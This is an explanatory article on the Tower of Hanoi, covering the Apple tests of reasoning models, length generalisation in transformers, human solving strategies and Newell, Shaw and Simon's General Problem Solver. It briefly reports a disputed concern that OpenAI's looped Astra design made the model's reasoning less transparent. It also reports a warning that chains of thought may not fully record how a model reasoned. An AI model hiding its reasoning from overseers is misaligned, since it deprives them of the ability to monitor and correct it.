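# Solving problems of any length: neural networks and classical algorithms on the Tower of Hanoi

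## The puzzle, the models and the claim

The Tower of Hanoi is a mathematical puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas introduced it in 1883, and it later became a standard exercise in programming courses because a program of a few lines solves it for any number of disks. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested some of the leading AI language models on the puzzle, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic and o3-mini from OpenAI. They reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the models solved small towers but failed at about eight disks.

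The same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used this contrast to argue about the future of AI in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*. He wrote that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957, and that first-semester students solve it routinely. If a billion-dollar system can't, he argued, the chances that models of this kind will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) "seem truly remote". His argument raises the questions of what Simon's program did, why neural networks that handle short problems fail on longer ones, and what such a failure shows about reasoning.

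Marcus's post and the Apple paper spread well beyond the research community. By 15 June the software developer Simon Willison was complaining that the paper had received far more attention than it deserved. The same class of models went on to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus set these successes beside the Apple result and described the effect as "intellectual whiplash".

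### Rules and notation

The disks start on the leftmost peg, largest at the bottom, and the aim is to rebuild the stack on the rightmost peg. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and puts it on another, and no disk may rest on a smaller one.

Shojaee and colleagues number the pegs 0, 1 and 2 from left to right, and the disks from 1 (the smallest) to n (the largest). They write a move as [disk, from peg, to peg], so [3, 0, 2] means moving disk 3 from peg 0 to peg 2. Their instructions to the models included this solution for three disks. The three right-hand columns list the disks on each peg after each move, from bottom to top.

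| Step | Move | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | [1, 0, 2] | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | [2, 0, 1] | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | [1, 2, 1] | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | [3, 0, 2] | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | [1, 1, 0] | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | [2, 1, 2] | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | [1, 0, 2] | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

The first three moves shift the two small disks out of the way, the fourth moves the large disk to its destination, and the last three put the small disks back on top of it. In the same way, the solution for n disks consists of two copies of the solution for n − 1 disks with a single move of the largest disk between them. It takes 2^n − 1 moves, the fewest possible.

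| Disks (n) | Moves in the shortest solution (2^n − 1) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 8 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 12 | 4,095 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves. Lucas's booklet told of priests moving a tower of 64 golden disks, which would take about 585 billion years at one move a second. The towers used to test language models are much smaller. The tallest in the revised Apple study has twelve disks. A tower needs twenty disks before its solution passes a million moves, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of many language model calls that completed a task of that length without a mistake.

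In the Apple tests, a model had to write out the entire list of moves, which for ten disks means more than three thousand numbers. The researchers then ran the list through a simulator that checked every move against the rules. Any legal sequence that ended with the full stack on peg 2 counted as correct, even if it was not the shortest, but one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

### How a language model produces an answer

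A neural network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. The weights start out random. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After millions of these changes, the network gives good answers on the examples. A person writes the instructions in a conventional program, but whatever rule a neural network follows is implicit in its weights, and training only adjusts that rule to fit the examples.

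In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Aatish Bhatia (2026) trained a network on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. Bhatia invented a language with 17 symbols: one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the blank square and a full stop to mark the end. Each "sentence" starts with 16 symbols that describe the scrambled board, followed by the number of each tile to slide, in order. Bhatia used a conventional algorithm to solve a million random boards, wrote each solution as a sentence, and trained the network to predict the next symbol at every point. Once the board has been described, predicting the next symbol correctly means playing the next move correctly.

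Those symbols are tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. In a model of ordinary language, a token is a word or part of a word, and a Tower of Hanoi move such as [1, 0, 2] splits into several tokens of digits and punctuation.

Bhatia's network is a transformer, like the much larger ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines the numbers at one position with those at other positions, giving more weight to the most relevant ones. For example, when the model is choosing a Hanoi move, attention can use information from the last place in the text where disk 1 moved. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

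The standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, however hard the choice. Some newer designs relax this limit. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, describes a "looped" transformer, which sends tokens through the same block of layers several times before it produces any output, and reports that OpenAI uses the method in part of its Astra model. OpenAI disputes an earlier press report that the technique may have made the model's thinking less transparent (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

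One pass through the layers yields one token. A program around the network picks it, either by taking the most probable token or by drawing at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. Then the whole text, new token included, goes back in at the bottom for the next pass. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

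where S(k) is the text so far, M is the model and ⊕ means "add to the end". They also offer an analogy. A person sits in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets completely, and within each ten seconds the person can read the board and add one word. Anything the person will need later has to go on the board. A language model is in the same position, since nothing carries over from one pass to the next except the text. (Real systems do store some intermediate numbers to save time, but only numbers that they could recompute from the text.)

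A conventional program for the Tower of Hanoi keeps the current state in memory and updates it after each move. A model that has written the first three moves of the three-disk solution has only those moves to work from. The list does not state that peg 2 is now empty and so free to take disk 3. The model has to infer this from the earlier moves, or find the next move some other way, in one pass through its layers per token. It can also write the state down and read it back later, but any mistake it writes becomes part of its input too.

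A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Each pass through the model can do only so much work, but the model can build on partial results it wrote in earlier passes, so the answer draws on the calculation of many passes. Levy and colleagues warn against reading the text as a full record of how the model reached its answer. Similarly, a person working at a whiteboard might do several sums mentally and write only the last result, or use private abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

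A reasoning model is a language model trained to routinely write long chains of thought. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Examples include OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the "thinking" version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues call these large reasoning models, and they compared some of them with ordinary versions of the same models to see what difference the extra writing makes.

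### Inside and outside the training data

Bhatia's network generalised well to boards outside its training set. On 3,000 new random boards, it played exactly the algorithm's moves on 2,996, found a different solution on two, and failed on two. It can't have done this from memory, because the training set covered about 0.00001 percent of the puzzle's more than ten trillion arrangements.

Bhatia then gave the network a board one slide from the solution. It made a few moves, tried to shift a tile that could not move, and lost. It lost in the same way on a board that was already solved. In both cases it gave its first wrong move a probability of more than 97 percent. These failures come from the training data. Only about one random board in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution, so a set of a million random boards will probably not contain one. Nearly solved positions came up in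 training only at the end of solutions that began from scrambled boards. Almost certainly no training sentence opened with a board one slide from the solution, so training had not penalised a rule that fails on such an opening.

A model generalises within the range of its training data when it gets new examples of the same kind right. It generalises beyond that range when it gets examples right that differ from all the training examples in some systematic way. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Bhatia's network failed on boards that were too easy, whereas the concern with the Tower of Hanoi is failure on longer problems. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) defines length generalisation as a model's ability to maintain its performance on sequences much longer than any in its training data.

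Binary addition is a clean test of whether a network has learned a method that works at any length. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains networks to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, such as 1011 + 0110 = 10001, then tests them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. An answer counts only if every digit is right. The schoolbook method of adding column by column and carrying works as well for 60 digits as for six, so a network that had learned it would pass. Ordinary transformers struggle with this test unless explicit markers show which digit is which.

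A perfect score on short Tower of Hanoi problems can mislead. The shortest solutions for one to six disks contain 120 moves in total. A list of those moves would solve every tower of up to six disks but would not solve a tower of seven. Tests on small towers alone could not distinguish the list from a real procedure, meaning a finite set of instructions that gives the right moves for any number of disks. More examples of the same size would not help much either. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, treat the number of examples and their length as separate axes, and find that training on longer inputs can be exponentially more efficient than training on more inputs.

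Marcus attributes the Apple result to a weakness he has argued for since 1998, that neural networks generalise inside the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. This explanation is easy to confirm for Bhatia's network, because Bhatia made the training data and can count what was in it. It is much harder to confirm for Claude or o3-mini. Their developers do not publish the training data, which probably includes many solutions to the Tower of Hanoi and code that generates them, so nobody outside the companies can say whether an eight-disk tower lies inside the range. Some researchers doubt that the range is the problem. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes failures on the puzzle to small random errors that accumulate over a long answer, in which case a model could have the right procedure and still almost never finish a tall tower.

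## What makes a procedure work for any number of disks

Each solution twice uses the solution for a tower with one disk fewer, so a few lines of code can produce the moves for a tower of any height.

### The recursive procedure

In the code below, `move_tower(k, from, to, spare)` moves the k smallest disks from peg `from` to peg `to`, using peg `spare` to hold disks temporarily.

```
move_tower(k, from, to, spare):
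    if k = 0: stop
    move_tower(k - 1, from, spare, to)
    move disk k from peg "from" to peg "to"
    move_tower(k - 1, spare, to, from)
```

The call `move_tower(n, 0, 2, 1)` solves the puzzle for n disks. The procedure is recursive, meaning it calls itself. Each call handles one disk fewer than the call that started it, so the chain of calls ends at k = 0, where there is nothing to move.

For three disks, the program cannot move disk 3 until it has moved the two smaller disks to peg 1, and it cannot move disk 2 until it has moved disk 1. So it opens three calls before it makes any move. The table shows the whole run. "2: 0→1" is short for the call that moves the two smallest disks from peg 0 to peg 1.

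| Step | Calls in progress | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3: 0→2, 2: 0→1, 1: 0→2 | [1, 0, 2] |
| 2 | 3: 0→2, 2: 0→1 | [2, 0, 1] |
| 3 | 3: 0→2, 2: 0→1, 1: 2→1 | [1, 2, 1] |
| 4 | 3: 0→2 | [3, 0, 2] |
| 5 | 3: 0→2, 2: 1→2, 1: 1→0 | [1, 1, 0] |
| 6 | 3: 0→2, 2: 1→2 | [2, 1, 2] |
| 7 | 3: 0→2, 2: 1→2, 1: 0→2 | [1, 0, 2] |

These are the seven moves of the worked example in the Apple tests. They show that the program works for three disks, but we need a proof to show that it works for every n. The usual proof is by induction. We first show that the program works for zero disks, then that if it works for k − 1 disks, it also works for k.

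Whenever the k smallest disks sit together on one peg, `move_tower` carries them to the target peg by legal moves and leaves every larger disk where it was. The proof is by induction on k. For k = 0, there is nothing to move. Suppose the claim holds for k − 1. Then the first inner call carries disks 1 to k − 1 to the spare peg, and the larger disks do not get in the way, because a small disk can always rest on a larger one. All the disks smaller than k are now on the spare peg, so disk k has nothing on top of it and the target peg holds only larger disks, or none. Disk k can therefore legally move there. The last inner call carries the k − 1 smaller disks onto it, so the claim also holds for k. Since it holds for 0, it holds for any number of disks.

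The argument for going from k − 1 disks to k is the same for every k. It covers the steps from 3 disks to 4 and from 3,000 to 3,001, so a program of fixed length can solve towers of any height.

The code also gives the number of moves. Write T(n) for the moves that the program makes with n disks. The two inner calls take T(n − 1) moves each, and disk n moves once, so

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(0) = 0.

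Adding 1 to both sides gives T(n) + 1 = 2(T(n − 1) + 1). So T(n) + 1 is 1 with no disks and doubles with each disk added, which means it equals 2^n, and T(n) = 2^n − 1.

No solution can be shorter than the program's. Disk n has to move at least once, and before its first move all the smaller disks have to be together on the peg that disk n is not moving from or to. Getting them there takes at least as many moves as the shortest solution for n − 1 disks. After the last move of disk n, the smaller disks are again together on one peg and have to move to the target, which takes at least that many moves again. So the length of the shortest solution satisfies the same equation as the number of moves the program makes.

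### Two rules that do without recursion

Recursion is not the only way to get these moves. The following iterative rule, which simply repeats two steps, is easier to carry out by hand:

1. On every odd-numbered move, move disk 1 to the next peg in a fixed cycle. The cycle is 0 → 2 → 1 → 0 if n is odd and 0 → 1 → 2 → 0 if n is even.
2. On every even-numbered move, make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is.

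There is only one such move because, of the two pegs without disk 1, one has the smaller top disk, and that disk can go onto the other peg but not the reverse. (An empty peg counts as having a very large disk. If both are empty, the tower is complete.)

With three disks, n is odd, so disk 1 goes from peg 0 to peg 2, then to 1, 0 and 2. These are moves 1, 3, 5 and 7 in the table. Moves 2, 4 and 6 are each the only legal move that leaves disk 1 in place. They take disk 2 to peg 1, disk 3 to peg 2, and disk 2 to peg 2. This gives the same solution.

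Disk 1 moves on every other move because moving it twice in a row wastes a move, and once another disk has moved, the only alternative to moving disk 1 is to undo that move. Disk 1 always moves in the same direction because of the recursion. Suppose the pegs are arranged in a circle, with 0 → 1 → 2 → 0 as clockwise. To move a tower one step clockwise, the disks above its largest disk first move one step anticlockwise to the spare peg. After the largest disk has moved, they move another step anticlockwise to the target. Each smaller tower therefore travels in the opposite direction to the tower it belongs to. The full tower goes anticlockwise, from peg 0 to peg 2, and the direction reverses n − 1 times between the full tower and disk 1. Disk 1 therefore moves anticlockwise when n is odd and clockwise when n is even.

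It is also possible to calculate each move from its number alone. Number the moves m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let p be the largest power of 2 that divides m. Then:

- the disk to move is 1 plus the number of zeros at the end of m in binary;
- it leaves peg (m − p) mod 3;
- it goes to peg (m + p) mod 3.

Here "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. The formulas are for odd n. For even n, swap pegs 1 and 2 in the answers. With three disks they give:

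| m | m in binary | p | Disk | From: (m − p) mod 3 | To: (m + p) mod 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 011 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 110 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The rule works because each disk moves at regular intervals. Disk 1 makes moves 1, 3, 5 and so on, disk 2 makes moves 2, 6, 10 and so on, and disk 3 makes moves 4, 12, 20 and so on. The move number m grows by 2^p between consecutive moves of disk p, so the "from" peg of each move matches the "to" peg of that disk's previous move.

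With this rule, anyone can find a given move without working out the ones before it. For example, 216 is 11011000 in binary, which ends in three zeros, so disk 4 moves on move 216 of the eight-disk solution. Here p is 8, and the formulas give a move from peg 1 to peg 2. Since the number of disks is even, pegs 1 and 2 swap, and disk 4 goes from peg 2 to peg 1.

The binary digits of a move's number also give its path through the recursion. From left to right, each 0 before the last 1 stands for the first inner call, each 1 before it stands for the second, and the last 1 stands for the move itself. Move 5 is 101 in binary, so the recursion reaches it through the second inner call of the three-disk job and then the first inner call of a two-disk job. These are the calls in progress at step 5 of the recursive run.

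### What grows and what stays the same

The three procedures give identical moves but have different memory requirements. The recursive program keeps a stack, a list of unfinished goals in which the newest is always finished first. The stack holds up to n goals, each with its two pegs and a record of its progress, and the program doesn't use the positions of the disks. The iterative rule involves no goals, but whoever follows it has to see where the disks are and keep one bit of memory that flips after every move, to tell odd moves from even ones. The direction of the cycle depends only on n, so counting the disks at the start settles it. The binary rule needs only a counter and the parity of n.

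Each disk can be on any of three pegs, and the rules fix the order of the disks on each peg, so a board with n disks has 3^n legal positions. Recording one of them takes log₂(3^n) bits, or about 1.58n. The counter needs only n bits because the shortest solution visits 2^n of those positions.

| Disks (n) | Recursive program | Legal positions (3^n) | Bits to record one position | Moves (2^n − 1) |
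|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 lines | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 5 lines | 6,561 | 13 | 255 |
| 12 | 5 lines | 531,441 | 20 | 4,095 |
| 20 | 5 lines | 3,486,784,401 | 32 | 1,048,575 |
| 64 | 5 lines | about 3.4 × 10^30 | 102 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |

The program has the same length for any number of disks, while the state grows in proportion to that number. For twenty disks, the state takes 32 bits, as much as four letters of plain text. The output, and any stored list of moves, roughly doubles in length with each added disk.

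A procedure works for any number of disks if its instructions are correct for every number, assuming the solver has enough memory and time. The five-line procedure is as correct for 64 disks as for three, although a computer making a billion moves a second would need about 585 years to solve the 64-disk puzzle. A solver that fails at twenty disks may therefore have a correct procedure but lose track of the 32 bits needed to record where the disks are.

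### Simon's comparison of strategies

People also solve the puzzle in more than one way. Herbert Simon's 1975 paper in *Cognitive Psychology*, "The functional equivalence of problem solving skills", analyses strategies that are functionally equivalent, in that they all solve the puzzle, but differ in what the solver has to know and remember. Goldwater (2010), in the lecture *Models of Problem Solving*, sorts Simon's strategies into four classes: breaking the problem into smaller ones, two simpler strategies in which the look of the board prompts each move, and rote learning. McAllister (1985), in *Problem Solving and Beginning Programming*, counts "four or five" and includes strategies based on regularities in the sequence of moves.

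Rote learning means memorizing a list of moves, so it does not carry over to larger towers. The solver has to store the whole list in long-term memory but needs very little short-term memory, just enough to keep track of the current place in the list.

Simon called the problem-decomposing strategy goal recursion. *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) traces it on a four-disk tower. To move disk 4 to the target peg (peg 2 in the notation used here), the solver must first move disk 3 to peg 1, which requires moving disk 2 to peg 2, which requires moving disk 1 to peg 1. Disk 1 is free, so the solver moves it and keeps the other three goals in memory. This is the recursive procedure carried out mentally, and it works for a tower of any height, with one more goal to remember for each extra disk.

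A computer's stack returns the right goal every time, but Altmann and Trafton argue that people have no such special store and must recall goals as they recall anything else. In their example, the solver forms the goal for disk 3 before the first move and needs it again only after the second. The solver spends the five to ten seconds in between on other thinking about the puzzle. Altmann and Trafton note that a solver who has forgotten a goal can work it out again from the board.

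A solver using a perceptual strategy relies on the board from the start. Welsh and Huizinga (2005), in *Tower of Hanoi disk-transfer task*, explain that this solver knows the largest disk must reach the target first but doesn't know to build a smaller tower on the spare peg. The solver often has to make an educated guess between two legal moves when placing the small disks. By contrast, a solver using goal recursion only has to know which goal comes next and does not have to keep checking the disks.

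A stricter version of looking at the board removes the guess. The solver finds the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg. Before that disk can move to its destination, every smaller disk has to be on the third peg, so the solver finds the largest smaller disk that is not there and makes moving it there the new goal. It repeats this step until nothing blocks the current disk, moves that disk, and starts the procedure again. The solver holds only one goal at a time, however tall the tower, but it has to check up to n disks before every move. This method is close to means-ends analysis, which Simon's earlier program used, and it works from any legal position, not just from a full tower on peg 0.

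The move-pattern strategy, which is the iterative rule, works for any number of disks and puts hardly any load on memory, provided the solver knows that disk 1's first move depends on whether n is odd or even. Someone who has practised only on three and five disks might well conclude that disk 1 always moves first to the target peg. With four disks, that solver would make fifteen legal moves and end with the complete tower on the wrong peg.

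Simon, quoted by McAllister, noted that "the strategies make different demands upon short-term memory". The demands also depend on whether the solver can see the disks. Fansher, Shah and Hélie (2022), in *The effect of mode of presentation on Tower of Hanoi problem solving*, gave 138 students a four-disk tower and then a five-disk one, with fifteen minutes for each. Some moved disks on a screen. Others had only a picture of the starting position, so they kept track of the disks mentally and called out their moves. The students with a screen were more likely to finish, but those working mentally took fewer moves and paused longer between them. Fansher and colleagues think that a visible board makes trial and error easy, while keeping the position in mind makes it so laborious that people plan. Like the students without a screen, a language model that writes out only a list of moves has no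 board to look at.

### Telling the strategies apart

Correct moves reveal little about which strategy a solver is using. The best evidence comes from one woman, who talked aloud while she worked on the five-disk tower for about 90 minutes, with no feedback from the experimenter. Anzai and Simon published the record in 1979, and VanLehn (1989) analyzed it line by line in *Rule acquisition events in the discovery of problem solving strategies*. The woman gave up her first attempt after eleven moves because she had correctly decided that her opening move was wrong. She then solved the tower three times with the same 31 moves.

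Her strategy kept changing as she worked. At first she just avoided certain moves. Next she tried to get the largest disk to the target, then the next largest. Then she planned backwards from a large disk to the smaller ones in its way, and finally she treated whole pyramids of disks as single objects. Every move except her first was optimal, so VanLehn could not identify these changes from her moves and relied on her pauses and what she said.

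A solver can find the shortest solution without a plan, just by avoiding certain moves. In *Tower-noticing triggers strategy-change in the Tower of Hanoi*, Ruiz and Newell (1989) describe a beginner's strategy, which they call guided trial and error, with two prohibitions: never move the same disk twice in a row, and never return a disk to the peg it most recently came from. These prohibitions determine every move after the first. After disk 1 moves, a different disk must move next, and only one such move is legal. After another disk moves, only disk 1 can move, and it has only one possible peg because it can't return to the one it just left. The strategy is therefore the iterative rule with the first move left to chance. A solver who tossed a coin for that move and then obeyed the prohibitions would have an even chance of solving a tower of any height in the fewest possible moves.

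Ruiz and Newell compared the woman in the 1979 record with two other people who solved the five-disk tower. All three began with guided trial and error. Two of them, including the woman, later switched to the recursive strategy suddenly, within a single move. The third never did. The difference was that the other two spoke of moving small towers as units while they planned.

Altmann and Trafton, citing Simon's 1975 paper, make the general point that successful performance by itself "proves little" about a solver's internal limits, except that its internal processes are enough for the task. Changing the task reveals more. The table shows what should happen if a solver uses each strategy without mistakes.

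| Strategy | A taller tower | A start from a scattered position | No view of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored list of moves | fails | fails | works |
| Iterative rule, with the parity condition | works | fails in general | works only if the solver can keep the position in mind |
| Binary rule | works | fails in general | works |
| Recursive program, as written above | works | fails in general | works |
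| Replanning from the board before each move | works | works | works only if the solver can keep the position in mind |

Marcus's argument relies on the taller-tower test. A solver that follows a stored list fails this test unless the list happens to include the taller tower, but all the other strategies pass. Only the scattered start distinguishes replanning from the other strategies. Welsh and Huizinga used starts of this kind with 81 students, who each had to solve 60 different four-disk problems in the minimum number of moves. Afterwards the students described how they had solved them, and those who mentioned more elements of goal recursion had solved more of the problems. So when the problems vary enough, the strategy affects the score.

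The binary rule and the recursive program pass and fail the same tests in the table, but timing might distinguish them. With four disks, a solver using recursion has to set up four goals before move 1, three before move 9, and none before any even-numbered move, while a solver using the binary rule does about the same small calculation before every move. Welsh and Huizinga report an earlier study in which people's pauses and errors followed the main cycles of the recursion.

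## What Simon's program did, and when

Herbert Simon wrote the program behind the 1957 claim with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. They called it the General Problem Solver (GPS) and described it in *Computers and Automation* (1959). Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems with methods closely tied to logic. GPS separated its general method for solving problems from the facts about each subject, so the same method could work on logic, trigonometry or a puzzle.

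The method is means-ends analysis: find a difference between the present state and the goal, choose an action that reduces it, and set up a smaller goal for whatever blocks that action. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrate it with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car needs a new battery, and the parent has to tell a repair shop that has batteries, so the parent looks for a telephone.

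They also meant GPS as a theory of human thinking. They asked college sophomores to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and built the program to match as closely as possible what the students said and wrote.

### Objects, operators and goals

GPS describes a problem in terms of objects, which are states of affairs, and operators, which turn one object into another. In chess, for example, the objects are positions and the operators are moves. Many operators work only on certain objects, just as a chess move may be legal in one position and illegal in another. A difference is a feature that varies between two objects.

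The program has three types of goal, each with its own method.

| Goal | Method |
|---|---|
| Transform object a into object b | Compare a with b. If they match, the goal is achieved. If not, take the hardest difference, set up a goal to reduce it, and then set up a goal to transform the resulting object into b. |
| Reduce a difference between a and b | Find an operator that affects this difference, and set up a goal to apply it to a. |
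| Apply an operator to a | Set up a goal to transform a into an object that the operator accepts, then carry out the operator. |

A transform goal leads to a reduce goal, which leads to an apply goal, which leads to another transform goal. GPS is therefore recursive, like the five-line program for the Tower of Hanoi.

For each new subject, someone has to give GPS the objects, the operators, a table of connections that lists which operators affect each difference, and a ranking of the differences from hardest to easiest. GPS works on the hardest difference first, even if this creates some easier differences. The ranking also keeps GPS from going in circles. If reducing one difference would first require reducing another that is no easier, GPS rejects the new goal and looks for a different operator.

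In one example from the 1959 article, GPS turns "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It first detects that R is on the wrong side and applies a rule that swaps the two halves of an "and". The remaining part then has an "if" where the target has an "or". The first rule that GPS finds works only on expressions that already contain an "or". Using it would first require changing the "if" to an "or", which is the difference GPS is meant to remove, so GPS rejects that goal. The next rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", and one more swap finishes the proof. The solution takes three rule applications and sixteen goals, including the rejected one.

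In a later version, described in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963), the general part took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and the information about logic another 2,100. To add a new subject, a programmer had to write the routine for comparing objects, the list of operators, the table of connections, the ordering of differences and several smaller items.

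### GPS on three disks

For the Tower of Hanoi, the objects are positions of the disks and the operators are moves. A simple choice is to define one difference for each disk, "disk k is on the wrong peg", and rank the largest disk's difference as the hardest. In the table of connections, only moves of disk k affect the difference for disk k. Disk k can move only when every smaller disk is on the third peg.

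With this information, the 1959 methods produce the following run. Each goal is indented under the goal that led to it.

```
1 Transform start into finish (hardest difference: disk 3)
  2 Reduce: disk 3 belongs on peg 2
    3 Apply [3, 0, 2]
      4 Transform: disks 1 and 2 belong on peg 1
        5 Reduce: disk 2 belongs on peg 1
          6 Apply [2, 0, 1]
            7 Transform: disk 1 belongs on peg 2
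              8 Reduce: disk 1 belongs on peg 2
                9 Apply [1, 0, 2]
                  10 Transform: nothing in the way   MOVE 1 [1, 0, 2]
              11 Transform: matches                  MOVE 2 [2, 0, 1]
        12 Transform: disks 1 and 2 belong on peg 1
          13 Reduce: disk 1 belongs on peg 1
            14 Apply [1, 2, 1]
              15 Transform: nothing in the way       MOVE 3 [1, 2, 1]
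          16 Transform: matches                      MOVE 4 [3, 0, 2]
  17 Transform: disks 1 and 2 belong on peg 2
    18 Reduce: disk 2 belongs on peg 2
      19 Apply [2, 1, 2]
        20 Transform: disk 1 belongs on peg 0
          21 Reduce: disk 1 belongs on peg 0
            22 Apply [1, 1, 0]
              23 Transform: nothing in the way       MOVE 5 [1, 1, 0]
          24 Transform: matches                      MOVE 6 [2, 1, 2]
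    25 Transform: disk 1 belongs on peg 2
      26 Reduce: disk 1 belongs on peg 2
        27 Apply [1, 0, 2]
          28 Transform: nothing in the way           MOVE 7 [1, 0, 2]
      29 Transform: matches                          DONE
```

The seven moves are the same as before. At goal 10, just before the first move, all ten goals are open, three for each disk and one to check that nothing blocks disk 1. GPS never rejects a goal, because only smaller disks can block a disk, and their differences rank as easier.

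Goals 4 to 16 carry the two smaller disks to peg 1, and goals 17 to 29 carry them on to peg 2. Each of these stretches is a complete run for a two-disk tower, with thirteen goals. A run for n disks likewise consists of three new goals and two complete runs for n − 1 disks, so the same information solves a tower of any height. If G(n) is the number of goals, then

G(n) = 2G(n − 1) + 3, with G(0) = 1,

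which gives G(n) = 2^(n+2) − 3. That is 29 goals for three disks, 125 for five and 1,021 for eight.

In Newell's version, each goal took up 100 to 150 words of memory, and the program had at most 16,000 words of working space. Keeping every goal for five disks in fast memory would have taken 12,500 to 18,750 words. The procedure is correct for any number of disks, but unless the program discarded finished goals or moved them to slower storage, it would have run out of room at five or six.

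Unlike the recursive program, GPS begins by comparing the present position with the goal, so it doesn't need to start from a full tower. If disk 3 is already on peg 2, GPS finds no difference for that disk and starts with disk 2.

GPS's success depends heavily on how the differences are ranked. Suppose someone ranks disk 1 as the hardest instead, leaving the program and the rules of the puzzle unchanged. GPS starts by moving disk 1 to peg 2, which is legal. Next it has to move disk 2 to peg 2, but it can't do that until disk 1 moves to peg 1. The difference for disk 1 now ranks as harder than the one for disk 2, so GPS rejects the goal of moving disk 1. It has no other way to get disk 2 to peg 2, so it stops after a single move.

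### When means-ends analysis succeeds

George Ernst, whose doctoral work at Carnegie was on GPS, worked out conditions that rule out this kind of failure. His 1969 article in the *Journal of the ACM*, "Sufficient Conditions for the Success of GPS", used the Tower of Hanoi as an illustration. The central condition is that the table of connections should be triangular. The rows of the table are the differences, with the hardest at the top, and the columns are the operators that remove them, in the same order. The table is triangular if nothing appears above the diagonal, which means that an operator for an easier difference never disturbs a harder one. GPS must also be able to prepare for each operator by removing only easier differences.

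For three disks, both requirements fit in one table.

| | Moves of disk 3 | Moves of disk 2 | Moves of disk 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disk 3** | changes peg | unaffected | unaffected |
| **Disk 2** | must be out of the way | changes peg | unaffected |
| **Disk 1** | must be out of the way | must be out of the way | changes peg |

Because of these properties, GPS succeeds from any position. The proof is again by induction. Suppose GPS can take the k − 1 smallest disks from any arrangement to any other without moving a larger disk. If disk k is on its target peg, GPS only has to rearrange the smaller disks. Otherwise, it can move the smaller disks to the third peg, move disk k to its target, and then rearrange the smaller ones. So it can do the same with k disks.

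Many puzzles have no such table. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, explains that GPS needs a series of subgoals it can reach without undoing earlier ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the largest disk can stay where it is once it reaches the target peg. In Rubik's Cube, the published solutions all disturb finished parts, at least temporarily, to put the remaining parts in place. Korf also tested whether a simple score could guide a program through the 2 × 2 × 2 version of the cube, which has 3,674,160 states. Four plausible scores, such as the number of pieces in the right place, were useless as estimates of the distance to the solution. States that scored close to the goal were further from it than the average state.

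Korf adds the qualification that every solvable puzzle has a series of subgoals that never need undoing, because each subgoal can be to get one move closer to the solution. But the only known ways to tell whether a move on the cube does this are a brute-force search or a table of all the states. For the Tower of Hanoi, a person can replace that enormous table with one difference per disk and a ranking by size.

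The choice of subgoals can also make an easy problem look hard. Korf gives the example of programs from the early 1970s that stacked toy blocks and had trouble because achieving one subgoal could spoil another. If the subgoals include putting the bottom block on the table, GPS can build the stack from the bottom up.

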